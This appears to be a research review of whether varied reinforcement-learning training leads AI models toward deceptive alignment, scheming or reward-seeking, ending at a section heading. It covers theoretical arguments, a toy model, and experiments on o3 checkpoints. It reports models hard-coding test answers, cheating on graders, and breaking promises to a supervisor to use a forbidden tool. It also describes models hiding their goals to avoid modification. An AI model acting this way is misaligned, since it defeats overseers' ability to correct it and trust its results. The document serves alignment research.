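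They distinguish internalization from modelling. Under internalization, training adjusts the agent's own goal until it matches the true goal. Under modelling, the agent learns what the true goal is as a fact about its environment, much like an employee learning a manager's tastes, and its own goal can stay the same.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate what they call deceptive alignment with a robot on a small grid that earns reward for reaching corner A but whose goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training covers the first two of five episodes. If the robot goes to B during training, training changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the last three. A robot that knows this does best by going to A until training ends. Deceptive alignment requires a goal that extends beyond the next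 change to the network, some knowledge of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end.

Adding distinguishing levels would not expose this robot, because it would go to A in every level it believed was part of training. Variety has to remove the wrong goal before the robot understands its situation, and there may be many wrong goals to remove. Hubinger and colleagues suppose that training reaches goals with shorter descriptions more easily. There are about a million binary descriptions shorter than 20 bits and about a billion shorter than 30, so the number of simpler wrong goals grows exponentially with the complexity of the true goal. One level can eliminate many of them, though. If each level ruled out half of those remaining, 20 levels would eliminate about a million, but it is difficult to find levels that informative.

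### Three kinds of model that would pass

In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger grants that moving the coin fixes CoinRun. He assumes that training on enough levels chosen to make the agent fail could fix other proxies too, and asks what kinds of model would then behave perfectly. An internally aligned model has the true goal as its own. A corrigibly aligned model cares about a pointer to the goal, such as "whatever this person wants", and works out what the goal is from what it knows. A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and complies in order to achieve it.

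The talk illustrates these motives with three people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants what God wants, Martin Luther because he is devoted to whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell.

The kind of model that training produces may depend on the order in which the network learns things. At first it has crude proxies, such as a faulty coin detector. It also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. To become internally aligned, it would have to perfect its coin detector before it understood training. According to the talk, this is unlikely for a complex goal, because each improvement to a proxy brings less reward than the last, while much of the early gain comes from understanding the world.

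The network would then know more about what training rewards than its proxies reflect, and it could get more reward by acting on that knowledge. A pointer would let it do so, but only if it points to the right thing. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees, for example, will follow a person if one is there when it hatches. According to the talk, it is easier to extend an existing proxy from coins in this episode to coins for ever. A model with that goal has a reason to use everything it knows about training to avoid modification.

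The talk also considers that the order may hardly matter and that training may favour compact solutions. An internally aligned model has to store the whole of a complicated goal, while a deceptively aligned one can store any simple long-term goal and reason from it to the behaviour that training rewards. This extra reasoning puts the deceptively aligned model at a disadvantage in speed.

The talk acknowledges that its three kinds of model are not exhaustive. Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Scheming AIs* that they leave out an important one, a model that wants reward in the current episode for its own sake. When a listener raised something similar, Hubinger replied that training could include cases where the number in the computer changes but the human's instructions do not, so caring about the number would be a mistake. This works only if something other than that number determines how training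 changes the network. A model that sought whatever determines the change would still pass those cases, just as a competent reward-seeker passes the minimax regret test when the reward is correct.

### Whether understanding comes before long-term goals

For language models, the order of learning may be more favourable than the talk suggests. Developers first train them to predict text, which teaches them what it means to follow an instruction or respect an ethical rule but does little to give them long-term goals. When reinforcement learning begins, a model may therefore already have a concept close to the true goal and no long-term goal that competes with it.

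The model might aim at its own slightly mistaken idea of what the developers want. It could not then pretend to share their goal, because it wouldn't know that its own goal was different. Training on a level that exposes the mistake would improve the model's idea of what they want, and therefore its goal. One critic who makes a similar argument puts the chance of deceptive alignment in the first transformative AI systems below 1%.

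The same critic doubts that training could extend a short-term goal in the way the talk describes, because each small step would have to improve performance. If training will last for months, a model that starts to care about the next hour instead of the next minute still gains nothing by pretending, and it may lose reward by sacrificing the present task. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously but does not think it rules the change out, since people have also underestimated what evolution could build in small steps, such as eyes.

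Developers might also train long-term goals into a model deliberately. Hubinger and colleagues think such goals are most likely to come from training that requires them, and Carlsmith gives the example of asking a model to make a company a lot of money over the next year. Task diversity matters because a broad enough collection of useful tasks will probably include some long ones.

Carlsmith puts the chance that a model performs well in substantial part to gain power later at about 25%. He assumes the model is somewhat better than human, has coherent goals, understands its situation and has trained by standard methods on diverse, long tasks. The critic disputes some of these assumptions, so the two estimates can't be compared directly, and both are personal judgements.

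On either view, the best time for varied training is early. Before a model understands that it is in training, it will act on a long-term goal even when doing so lowers its reward, so training can weaken the goal. Once it understands, the same level may only teach it to hide the goal. Carlsmith warns that designers may not think of the right levels or know when the model begins to understand that it is in training, and that a model that has read much of the internet may be close to understanding this from the start.

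### The argument that every fixed proxy fails somewhere

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* goes further and argues that an agent moving between very different and complex environments can do well in all of them only by aiming at what the reward function measures. A wrapper-mind is an agent whose thinking all serves one fixed goal. The essay accepts that habits are faster and often good enough in a narrow environment. But across varied environments, according to the essay, any proxy, or any combination of habits that amounts to one, will conflict with the reward function somewhere.

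The essay also argues for an extreme form of the amplifier thesis, in which such an agent would pursue only this goal. Some training environments will offer few resources or a low chance of success. An agent that spends effort on other goals will sometimes fail in them, and training will weaken those goals. Missing a chance to gather useful resources will also reduce the agent's reward at some point, so training will favour taking every such chance.

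In the discussion below the essay, a critic objects that the first step is close to a tautology. If varied training produces an agent with some other goal, a defender can always reply that the training wasn't varied enough. The argument is testable only if variety can be measured independently of the result. The critic also suggests that enough variety might take a trillion episodes, and that a capable agent could find a way to avoid further changes long before then.

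The critic's other objection is that an agent can know the reward function down to its exact code and still not care about it. The essay's author accepts that deceptive alignment remains possible and relies instead on a claim about how the agent thinks. If an agent meets too many situations to store a habit for each, it needs a way to produce new habits as it goes. This claim resembles the 2019 argument for learned search and has the same limitation, because an agent could use this ability to serve whatever goal it already has.

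The argument about resources conflates two kinds of power-seeking. An agent can gather resources because they help with the current task, as when the mice in Keys and Chests collected keys, or because it wants power after the task is over. Carlsmith notes that power may be useful in many episodes even if training never rewards the agent for seeking it beyond the episode. Task diversity may encourage a habit of gathering resources, but designers can also vary the levels within each task and include some where grabbing power loses reward, which can teach the agent when to stop.

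### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define mathematically which goals can remain after training. They treat a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state the agent can be in. A goal is training-compatible if, in every state the agent visited in training, the trained agent takes the best action for that goal. In the original CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both training-compatible.

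Each newly visited state adds a condition that a goal must meet. So as long as the agent behaves as before in the old states, more variety can rule out goals but can't add any. For example, "reach the end" is ruled out once the agent has learned to fetch coins from other places. But training doesn't limit the values a goal can assign to states the agent has never visited, and Krakovna and Kramar show what this could lead to.

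They imagine an agent in a new state where it can either shut down or carry on. Shutting down earns its reward once. If the agent carries on, it can reach n other states, which we can call rooms, and return to each one repeatedly. Let V be the number of visits it can make to a room, with later visits counting for less. If the agent can enter a room immediately and stay there, and γ is 0.9, then V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The proof requires V to be more than 1 and no reward to be negative. It works by swapping rewards:

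1. Take a goal for which shutting down is best. For example, shutting down is worth 8 and a certain room is worth 0.5 per visit, or 5 in total.
2. Swap the two numbers. Shutting down is now worth 0.5 and the room is worth 8 per visit, or 80 in total, so the agent carries on.
3. The swap changes nothing in the states visited during training, so the new goal is also training-compatible.
4. Each of the n rooms gives a different swap. For every goal that favours shutting down, there are therefore at least n that favour carrying on.

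The share of training-compatible goals that favour carrying on is thus at least n/(n + 1), which is 90% if there are nine rooms. Training on more levels would not change this fraction if none of them included the new state or the states beyond it. More varied training helps only if it includes those states, and then the theorem may no longer apply, because it assumes that the agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

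The fraction is a probability only if training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar state this as a simplifying assumption, but it is a demanding one because it implies that what an agent learns to value in familiar states has no bearing on what it values in unfamiliar ones. In Brown and Young's maze agents, however, attraction to particular colours and shapes carried over to new objects fairly predictably.

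Avoiding shutdown, in the theorem's sense, also includes a lot of harmless behaviour, such as sitting in a room for ever without gaining power over anyone. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a broader objection to arguments of this kind, which rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as power. Thorstad examines the leading defences of this thesis and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity.

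Counting goals is generally a weak guide to what training produces. Carlsmith compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner from the fact that his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, which is little help if Bob prefers Mexican food. Carlsmith still finds it worrying that so many different goals would lead a model to scheme, and thinks scheming deserves substantial weight as a possibility unless there is some reason training would avoid it. That seems to me a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how much weight to give the possibility.

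### Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris, looks at causes instead of numbers of goals. It asks which motives lead a model to act in ways that make training strengthen those same motives. For a model that learns to write code, the chain of causes might be:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

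Here, a motive has influence in deployment if it still affects what the model does once people are using it. Three families of motives can gain this influence equally well. Fitness-seekers aim for reward or for influence in deployment, while schemers aim for long-term results beyond it. Kludges are collections of narrower motives that together earn as much reward as possible. A kludge might combine a drive to pass tests with a drive to please the reward model, and some of its motives might operate only in certain contexts.

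Whether training strengthens a motive can also depend on what the model is able to do. Suppose a model's motive is to get a high reward figure in its log files. Training strengthens this motive if the model can raise the figure only by passing tests, but the motive no longer gives the model an advantage in training if it learns to edit the log without affecting the reward that training uses.

Variety puts kludges at a disadvantage when a model meets a new kind of task. The model may have no narrow motive that fits, but still know what would score well. If it acts on that knowledge, it earns reward, and training strengthens a broader motive such as reward-seeking. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research adds that training may reinforce a motive in more circumstances if it applies everywhere. With 100 kinds of task, a narrow motive that works in one gets stronger only there, while a desire to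 score well could get stronger in all of them. Whether the general motive overtakes the narrow ones depends on how fast each grows, which a 2026 simulation of reward-seeking explores.

But training may require only a kludge. Mallen and Shlegeris think it highly plausible that developers will use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one motive for each could be enough. An AI trained on ten thousand programming tasks, all scored by tests and a single reward model, might need only the two drives described above. Counting tasks can therefore overstate the pressure towards a general motive, much as counting CoinRun's 100,000 levels overstated the pressure to pursue the coin. The number of different ways to earn reward is probably a better measure of that pressure.

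Kludges have other advantages. A habit tied to a context is faster than working out what the grader wants, and training can strengthen a motive only if it already affects what the model does. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without using some cheats that would have earned reward, because the models never tried them. Such models stay closer to the behaviour they learned from text.

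Adding more kinds of task usually means adding more graders, each of which can mistakenly reward something other than what the developers want. Task diversity can therefore put the intended motive at a disadvantage even as it removes simple proxies.

Training with a faulty grader might also change the model's beliefs instead of its motives. Suppose a test accepts only a wrong answer, and a well-meaning model loses reward because it refuses to hard-code that answer. After enough losses, it might come to believe that the developers want it to hard-code answers in such cases. It would then cheat like a reward-seeker, but might stop if someone convinced it that the developers disapproved.

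Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. Its examples include writing expected answers into programs and playing down problems, but these could still be separate tricks rather than products of a single drive.

### Why a schemer might turn into a fitness-seeker

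Schemers and fitness-seekers both have motives that apply to every task, so variety alone does little to separate them. However, a schemer needs extra reasoning to keep in mind that reward is only a means and to notice when another course would serve its goal better. Redwood Research suggests that if the model never uses this reasoning in training, it may gradually lose it and become a fitness-seeker.

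A model that pursues reward as a means to another goal through a long period of training could end up wanting reward for its own sake. Carlsmith compares this to spending a million years stacking bricks in a desert to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps altering your brain to make you a better bricklayer. You might end up caring more about bricks than about the charity.

The extra reasoning also takes computation. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the extra computation might be small compared with what a complex task already requires. Carlsmith guesses that it still outweighs whatever a schemer saves by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of its capacity to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up about a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand what its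 developers want, and so saves only on how it connects that understanding to its motives.

Selection by developers could have the opposite effect. They might test a model by truthfully offering it high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept if it believes them. A schemer would have reason to refuse, because accepting could reveal its motives. So would an influence-seeker, a fitness-seeker that wants to stay in use. Retraining models until they refuse may therefore remove the reward-seekers and leave motives that are harder to detect. More varied tests would help only if developers kept some of them out of this process.

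### What the selection model leaves out

The behavioural selection model treats training as if it selected motives by the reward they earn, regardless of what the AI learned earlier. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that early events could have lasting effects. An AI that gets caught cheating a few times early on might never try subtler cheating that would have succeeded. Two AIs with the same varied training could therefore end up with different motives.

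The model also barely covers what happens when an AI system thinks about its own goals. Mallen has since called this a major omission and said that reflection might turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. Both evolution and culture have shaped human motives, and AI systems that share memories and communicate over long periods might similarly influence one another.

Redwood Research doubts that fitness-seeking would be stable under reflection. For example, it is unclear what "reward" would mean to a system that controlled its own reward process. A model that wants reward in the current episode also has little reason to preserve that desire, whereas even a weak long-term goal gives it a reason to preserve that goal. A model could therefore finish training as a fitness-seeker with a weak long-term goal and later become more like a schemer without further training.

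## A 2026 model of how reward-seeking could spread across environments

Whether a general motive such as reward-seeking overtakes narrower habits depends on how common it is at the start, how well it works and how fast the habits improve. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post by a co-author of a study on training models not to scheme, presents a small mathematical model of these quantities. It hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

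According to the post, reward-seeking need not develop. A model could memorize a good action for every training situation and never represent reward, however long the training lasted. But some models have started reasoning about reward without anyone intending it, and the post is about when we should expect this.

### Two ways to attempt a task

An environment here is a kind of task with its own way of scoring, such as a set of coding problems checked by tests. In each attempt, the model either reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that, or it doesn't. Three numbers describe each environment:

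- p is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking;
- s is the reward-seeking skill, the average reward of those attempts;
- l is the local skill, the average reward of all other attempts.

The expected reward is ps + (1 − p)l, where p is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, s is their average reward, and l is the average reward of the rest. If p is 1%, s is 0.8 and l is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.503.

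Training changes all three numbers. The equations below are a reconstruction that fits the post's description, not a copy of its own formulas. They treat training as a steady climb towards higher expected reward, and they track the log-odds of each number, ln(p/(1 − p)) for the share, so that it always stays between 0 and 1:

- rate of change of the log-odds of p = A · p(1 − p)(s − l)
- rate of change of the log-odds of s = B · p · s(1 − s)
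- rate of change of the log-odds of l = C · (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

The post calls A, B and C learnabilities. Reward-seeking becomes more common whenever it earns more reward than the alternative (s > l). Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. A rare habit therefore has two disadvantages, because training seldom reinforces it and the model gets little practice at it.

Both skills can eventually reach a perfect score, and practising one doesn't improve the other. The post describes this separation as probably unrealistic, since a model that gets better at programming should do so whether or not it is thinking about the tests. In a more realistic version, according to the post, local learning also improves the reward-seeking skill. That would make it easier for reward-seeking to win, so the post studies the harder case, where the skills improve separately.

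### One environment

When a model trains in a single environment, reward-seeking can outcompete the local skill in two ways. It may earn more reward from the start, as long as the local skill does not catch up too quickly. For example, a model that thinks about how the tests will check its program might handle an odd input that its usual approach misses. Or reward-seeking may start with no advantage but improve fast enough to overtake the local skill.

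If reward-seeking starts out rare, it often fails to spread even with an early advantage. Nearly all the practice goes to the local skill, which catches up while reward-seeking is still rare. Reasoning about reward then offers no advantage, and the habit declines.

### Many identical environments

Now suppose there are N environments with the same starting values, and a fraction c of the learning in each one carries over to each of the others. Each learnability is then multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)c. With 101 environments and c = 0.1, learning is 11 times as fast as in a single environment.

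The reward-seeking habit, the reward-seeking skill and the local skill can each have a different c. If all three values are equal, extra environments speed everything up by the same factor and don't change the outcome. If the local skill transfers less than the other two, each extra environment helps reward-seeking get established before the local skill catches up. If it transfers more, extra environments make reward-seeking less likely to win.

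This illustration uses the reconstructed equations. Reward-seeking starts at 1% of attempts, with s = 0.8 and l = 0.5. A is 1, and B and C are 0.1. The reward-seeking habit and skill transfer fully between environments, but the local skill doesn't transfer. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Environments | Share of reward-seeking attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | rises to about 1.1%, then falls to about 0.4% by time 1,000 |
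| 5 | rises to about 1.7%, then falls to about 0.2% by time 1,000 |
| 10 | passes 50% at about time 85 |
| 100 | passes 50% at about time 4 |

The tipping point is between 5 and 10 environments. With 5, reward-seeking rises higher than with 1 but then falls further, because a habit that transfers well across environments also weakens in all of them once it stops being rewarded.

If the local skill also transferred fully, training in 100 environments would give the same result as training in one, but 100 times sooner. Reward-seeking would rise to about 1.1% and then decline.

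### The critical number of environments

*Physics of RL* defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs. On a log-log plot, the critical diversity against the starting share of reward-seeking is nearly a straight line, so the relation is roughly a power law.

The reconstruction suggests why. If the model makes one attempt in each environment, an average of one attempt will be reward-seeking whether the starting share is 1% across 100 environments or 0.1% across 1,000. If the habit and its skill transfer fully, the model learns about as much from that one attempt in either case. The effect therefore depends on the starting share multiplied by the number of environments, at least while reward-seeking is rare. In the example, a starting share of 0.1% would move the tipping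 point to between about 50 and 100 environments.

According to this model, making reward-seeking ten times rarer before reinforcement learning would let a developer train on about ten times as many environments before reward-seeking took over. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a different model to study the same stage of development, and also finds that the strategies an AI tries at first can determine which one training eventually reinforces.

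However, the power law depends on how one models training. The post compares its equations to replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary biology in which a type's share grows in proportion to its current size. If reward-seeking followed that rule exactly, the critical number of environments would grow only with the logarithm of how rare reward-seeking was at the start. Lowering its starting share from 1% to 0.1% would require about one and a half times as many environments, instead of ten times as many. Both rules predict that variety helps reward-seeking under the right conditions, but they differ greatly in how much protection a low starting share gives.

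### Varied environments

Real environments differ, so the post also simulates a varied set. Each environment is a point in an abstract space, and learning transfers more between points that are close together. Starting shares, skills and learnabilities vary randomly across environments. The post runs simulations with between 1 and 10,000 environments to find the smallest number at which the average share of reward-seeking passes a threshold.

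The post reports results for three arrangements of the points, including one in 100 dimensions. In all three, the critical number is again nearly linear in the starting share, with similar slopes. The actual values mean little, because each space was rescaled to bring the critical number into a convenient range.

From these simulations, *Physics of RL* concludes that more variety favours reward-seeking if reward-seeking earns more than local skill on average and transfers at least as well. The transfer condition is weaker than for identical environments, where adding more makes no difference if the two transfer equally well. One likely reason is that a larger varied set is more likely to include a few environments where reward-seeking starts out common or works unusually well. It can take hold there and spread to the others.

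If reward-seeking earns less on average than local skill, training that discourages it in one environment also discourages it in others. Adding environments then suppresses the habit faster, unless skill at reward-seeking improves quickly enough to overtake local skill. If local skill transfers better than reward-seeking, it catches up sooner as environments are added, so variety can protect against reward-seeking.

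The choice of which environments to add therefore matters. Programming tasks scored by similar tests would lie close together in the abstract space, so a kludge's narrow drive to pass tests would transfer well among them. Environments with very different graders would lie further apart, which would weaken the narrow drive. But they could also weaken the transfer of reward-seeking if the model had to learn separately what each grader rewards.

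### Objections to the model

In one of several objections to the post, a reader argued that its model should include how hard a skill is to learn, which could help or hinder reward-seeking. A single reward-seeking skill that works everywhere could be much easier to learn than hundreds of local ones, so it might win out however rare it was at first. But if reward-seeking only works once the AI has also learned the local skill, it takes extra learning for little benefit. The post also leaves out any disadvantage of thinking itself, such as a penalty on long reasoning.

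Things other than reward-seeking also transfer between environments. One reader gave the example of arithmetic, which is useful in many of them and has nothing to do with seeking reward. A second reader thought the same was true of most of the abstract reasoning skills that developers want. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis, because the model counts all such skills as local. If training on varied tasks mainly teaches an AI to calculate, plan and check its work, these "local" skills could transfer very well, and the condition that favours reward-seeking might fail.

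A reader of the post questioned whether reasoning about reward would be easier to improve than more specific drives. Reasoning about reward might lead a model to try effective strategies and help it carry lessons from one task to another. But a specific drive, such as wanting to make programs run fast, could make the best strategy in its own domain easier to notice.

Reward-seeking also does not necessarily lead to bad behaviour. The post's author said in the discussion that the model does not separate good outcomes from bad ones. Away from its training tasks, a reward-seeker might behave very badly, or it might behave well by doing what a good grader would reward in the new situation. The model also does not specify what "reward" means to the AI, which could be the grader's opinion, the update to its network or a number stored in a computer.

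The same equations could describe other general habits, such as seeking power as a means to other ends. But a result about reward-seeking would not automatically apply to those habits, because each would need its own advantage in training and its own ability to transfer.

### How to test it

The post's author thinks that trying to test the model on existing training runs would be hopelessly difficult, because nobody could isolate any single assumption. The post proposes building small language-model experiments in which researchers can measure the model's quantities and perhaps set them:

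1. Choose a language model and a set of environments where reasoning about reward improves its score. Fine-tuning or changes to the environments could create this advantage.
2. Fine-tune the model to reason about reward often enough that a short training run can reinforce it.
3. Train separate copies on one environment each. Check whether reward-seeking follows the predicted S-shaped curve, whether a larger advantage makes it spread faster, and how much the habit and skills transfer to environments outside training.
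4. Train further copies on several environments at once, and check whether reward-seeking now wins from a lower starting share.

The last comparison would test the hypothesis most directly. It should hold the total amount of training constant, since otherwise the effect of extra training could be mistaken for an effect of variety. It should also include environments where the same skills help but reasoning about reward does not, to show whether variety favours reward-seeking in particular or general skills of any kind.

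The share of reward-seeking attempts is also harder to measure than the model implies. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that an AI model can act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them in its written reasoning. Ordinary performance scores don't reliably reveal reward-seeking either. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, language models learned to exploit loopholes in four test environments, and in some cases their scores stayed the same or improved as the hidden shortcut became more common.

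### What existing experiments measure

No published experiment seems to have trained copies of a model on different numbers of environments and then measured reward-seeking in each copy, though several studies have done part of this.

*RLVE* (2025) varied the number of environments but measured only skill. It trained the same four language models on collections of different sizes and tested them on 50 environments kept out of training. Models trained on larger collections consistently did better. The quantity of data does not explain this, since even one environment can generate unlimited problems. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming problems with training on 20,000 synthetic ones spread over four environments. A small Llama model trained on the synthetic set did better on mathematics tests, which were outside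 its training.

These models clearly learned something that transferred to new tasks, and ordinary reasoning skill is the obvious candidate. This supports the arithmetic objection and suggests that the assumption of no local transfer favors reward-seeking too much. But neither result rules out that reasoning about the grader contributed to the improvement.

Other studies measure whether cheating spreads, usually after training on a fixed set of tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on example solutions, trained them with reinforcement learning in a single environment where cheating was possible, and then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The cheating rate on HumanEval rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning but reached 17% after reinforcement learning. The cheats worked differently in the two settings,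 so the models had carried over something broader than one specific trick.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports more trouble producing cheating with reinforcement learning, using about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize cheating from one coding problem to another. GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily in its supervised fine-tuning experiments. Transfer therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the tasks, so results from one model family might not apply to others.

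The habit can spread a long way when training supplies examples of it. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. The model's rate of cheating when cheating required significant harm rose from 28% to 78%. Because the training examples already contained cheating, the result shows that cheating can transfer, but not whether reinforcement learning would have produced the habit. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* also found such transfer in several settings, but describes its practical importance as very uncertain.

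The closest case to the post's hypothesis is *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the experiment with deliberately varied cheats. Its results are consistent with models having learned to seek apparent success, but mostly on tasks similar to those in training. One reader of the experiment's write-up suggested that this was because almost all the environments involved software engineering. That would fit the toy model, where a habit can spread among similar environments without reaching distant ones. But the experiment had no comparison group with fewer or more varied environments, so it cannot show whether variety affected the results.

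Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to encourage reward-seeking, for much the same reason that *Physics of RL* gives. They measured reward-seeking at four points in one training run of OpenAI's o3, which tests the effect of more training but not of more varied training.

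## Reward-seeking measured during the training of OpenAI's o3

Developers are training language-model agents on growing collections of tasks and environments, according to *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a research pipeline that generated 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. Agents trained on 10 of these environments did very badly, those trained on 100 did much better, and those trained on 526 did better still. Developers therefore have a strong reason to broaden training, regardless of how it affects their models' motives.

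*Physics of RL* predicts that broad training makes models reward-seeking, and a large production run is a good place to look for this. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, examined four checkpoints from the training of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

### Giving a model beliefs about its grader

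A competent reward-seeker behaves well whenever the grader rewards the right things, so Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about the grader and check whether its behaviour changes. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on these beliefs.

Reading the model's reasoning is a simpler way to detect reward-seeking, but it misses some cases. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt can also mislead, because a capable model may suspect a test. When GPT-5.5 had to choose between the code style a grader rewarded and the style users wanted, it treated the choice as a test and wrote what users wanted. A reward-seeker would do the same if it thought the real grader was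 checking whether it did what users wanted.

The researchers instead give the model under test the belief by finetuning it on thousands of documents that treat an invented fact as true. A language model writes these documents, which include memos, news articles and academic papers. This method puts nothing suspicious in the prompt. The documents describe what the grader wants but never how AI models respond, so the model under test has no example to copy.

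Most of the invented facts concern Python style choices where neither option is right or wrong. The choices are whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact one-line expression) or a longer for-loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors gracefully or stop at once.

### Why one belief is not enough

If a model starts writing comprehensions after reading that the grader rewards them, it might want the reward, or it might have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In early trials, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that leadership would want to comply, and wrote them. Behaviour in these trials shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the shift didn't show whom the model was trying to please.

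The solution is to teach each copy of the model about two authorities that disagree. One copy reads that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and a second copy reads the reverse. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half for each authority. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the grader gap as

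grader gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − rate(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions),

where both rates are for comprehensions. If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points. A negative gap would mean that users had more influence than the grader. Anything that makes comprehensions equally more common in both copies, such as having read so much about them, cancels out.

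The researchers use log-odds for most comparisons because a rate already near 0 or 100% can't move much further. In the example, the gap becomes ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.4/0.6), or about 1.25. They also compare the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with EU law, which serves as a control because it has little bearing on writing code.

### How the gap changed during training

For each checkpoint, the researchers finetuned 36 copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets involved a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

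On average, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints. The researchers estimated the probability of an increase at 1.000 for each pairing. This estimate accounts for the limited number of test answers but not for chance differences between finetuning runs, because they ran each condition only once. Those differences are probably small. When the researchers repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, the final rates stayed within a 4-point range, although those runs shared most of their documents.

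The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model had not just become more responsive to authorities in general. But those gaps started near zero, so they would have stayed small even if the model had come to respond twice as strongly to everything it had read, while an existing gap in the grader's favour would have doubled. The control therefore can't fully separate a stronger preference for the grader from a stronger response to the documents.

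The increase also varied by type of task. It was clear on short Python problems, but on a set of standard programming exercises the probability that it had occurred was only 60 to 81%, depending on the pairing. On coding tasks built around an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

### Honesty that depended on the grader

Code style has no moral importance, so the researchers repeated the experiment, testing honesty instead. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

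They then gave the model a coding task that it could complete only with a restricted tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. These are the rates at which the model made the promise and broke it:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
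| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

After finetuning on documents in which the grader rewards completion, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as before. This is what one would expect if it already assumed that finishing the task earned the reward. Finetuning on documents with the opposite claim changed its behaviour dramatically. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model more honest, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length.

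In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the tests would fail without the tool, called its plan deception, and carried it out.

The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Its beliefs about the grader had little effect on its behavior at the early checkpoint but a large effect at the late one. A model like this could behave honestly in every test where it expects the grader to reward honesty, so its good results would not show how it behaves elsewhere.

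### Whether better recall explains the increase

The invented facts appeared more often in later checkpoints' reasoning. On the ten task sets with moral conflicts, the share of the longest pieces of reasoning that included them rose from about 1% to 11%. Some of the growth in the grader gap could therefore come from better recall.

To check this, Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled at least one authority's preference. The average gap still grew. But the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten sets, and none on several.

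The filter also let through answers that recalled only the grader's preference. In another published transcript, the late checkpoint used single quotation marks because it recalled the grader's preference for them but not leadership's preference for double ones. It was trying to please the grader without knowingly defying leadership. Thinking of the grader first is arguably part of reward-seeking, so better recall and a stronger motive may be hard to separate even in principle.

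Other explanations accounted for the increase less well. It remained when the researchers compared answers with reasoning of similar length, and when they used percentages instead of log-odds. The late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the difference was about the same for every authority. The researchers have not yet tested the grader against Python's official style guide, which would check whether the model just favours whatever seems most closely connected to code.

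### Testing the method on models with known aims

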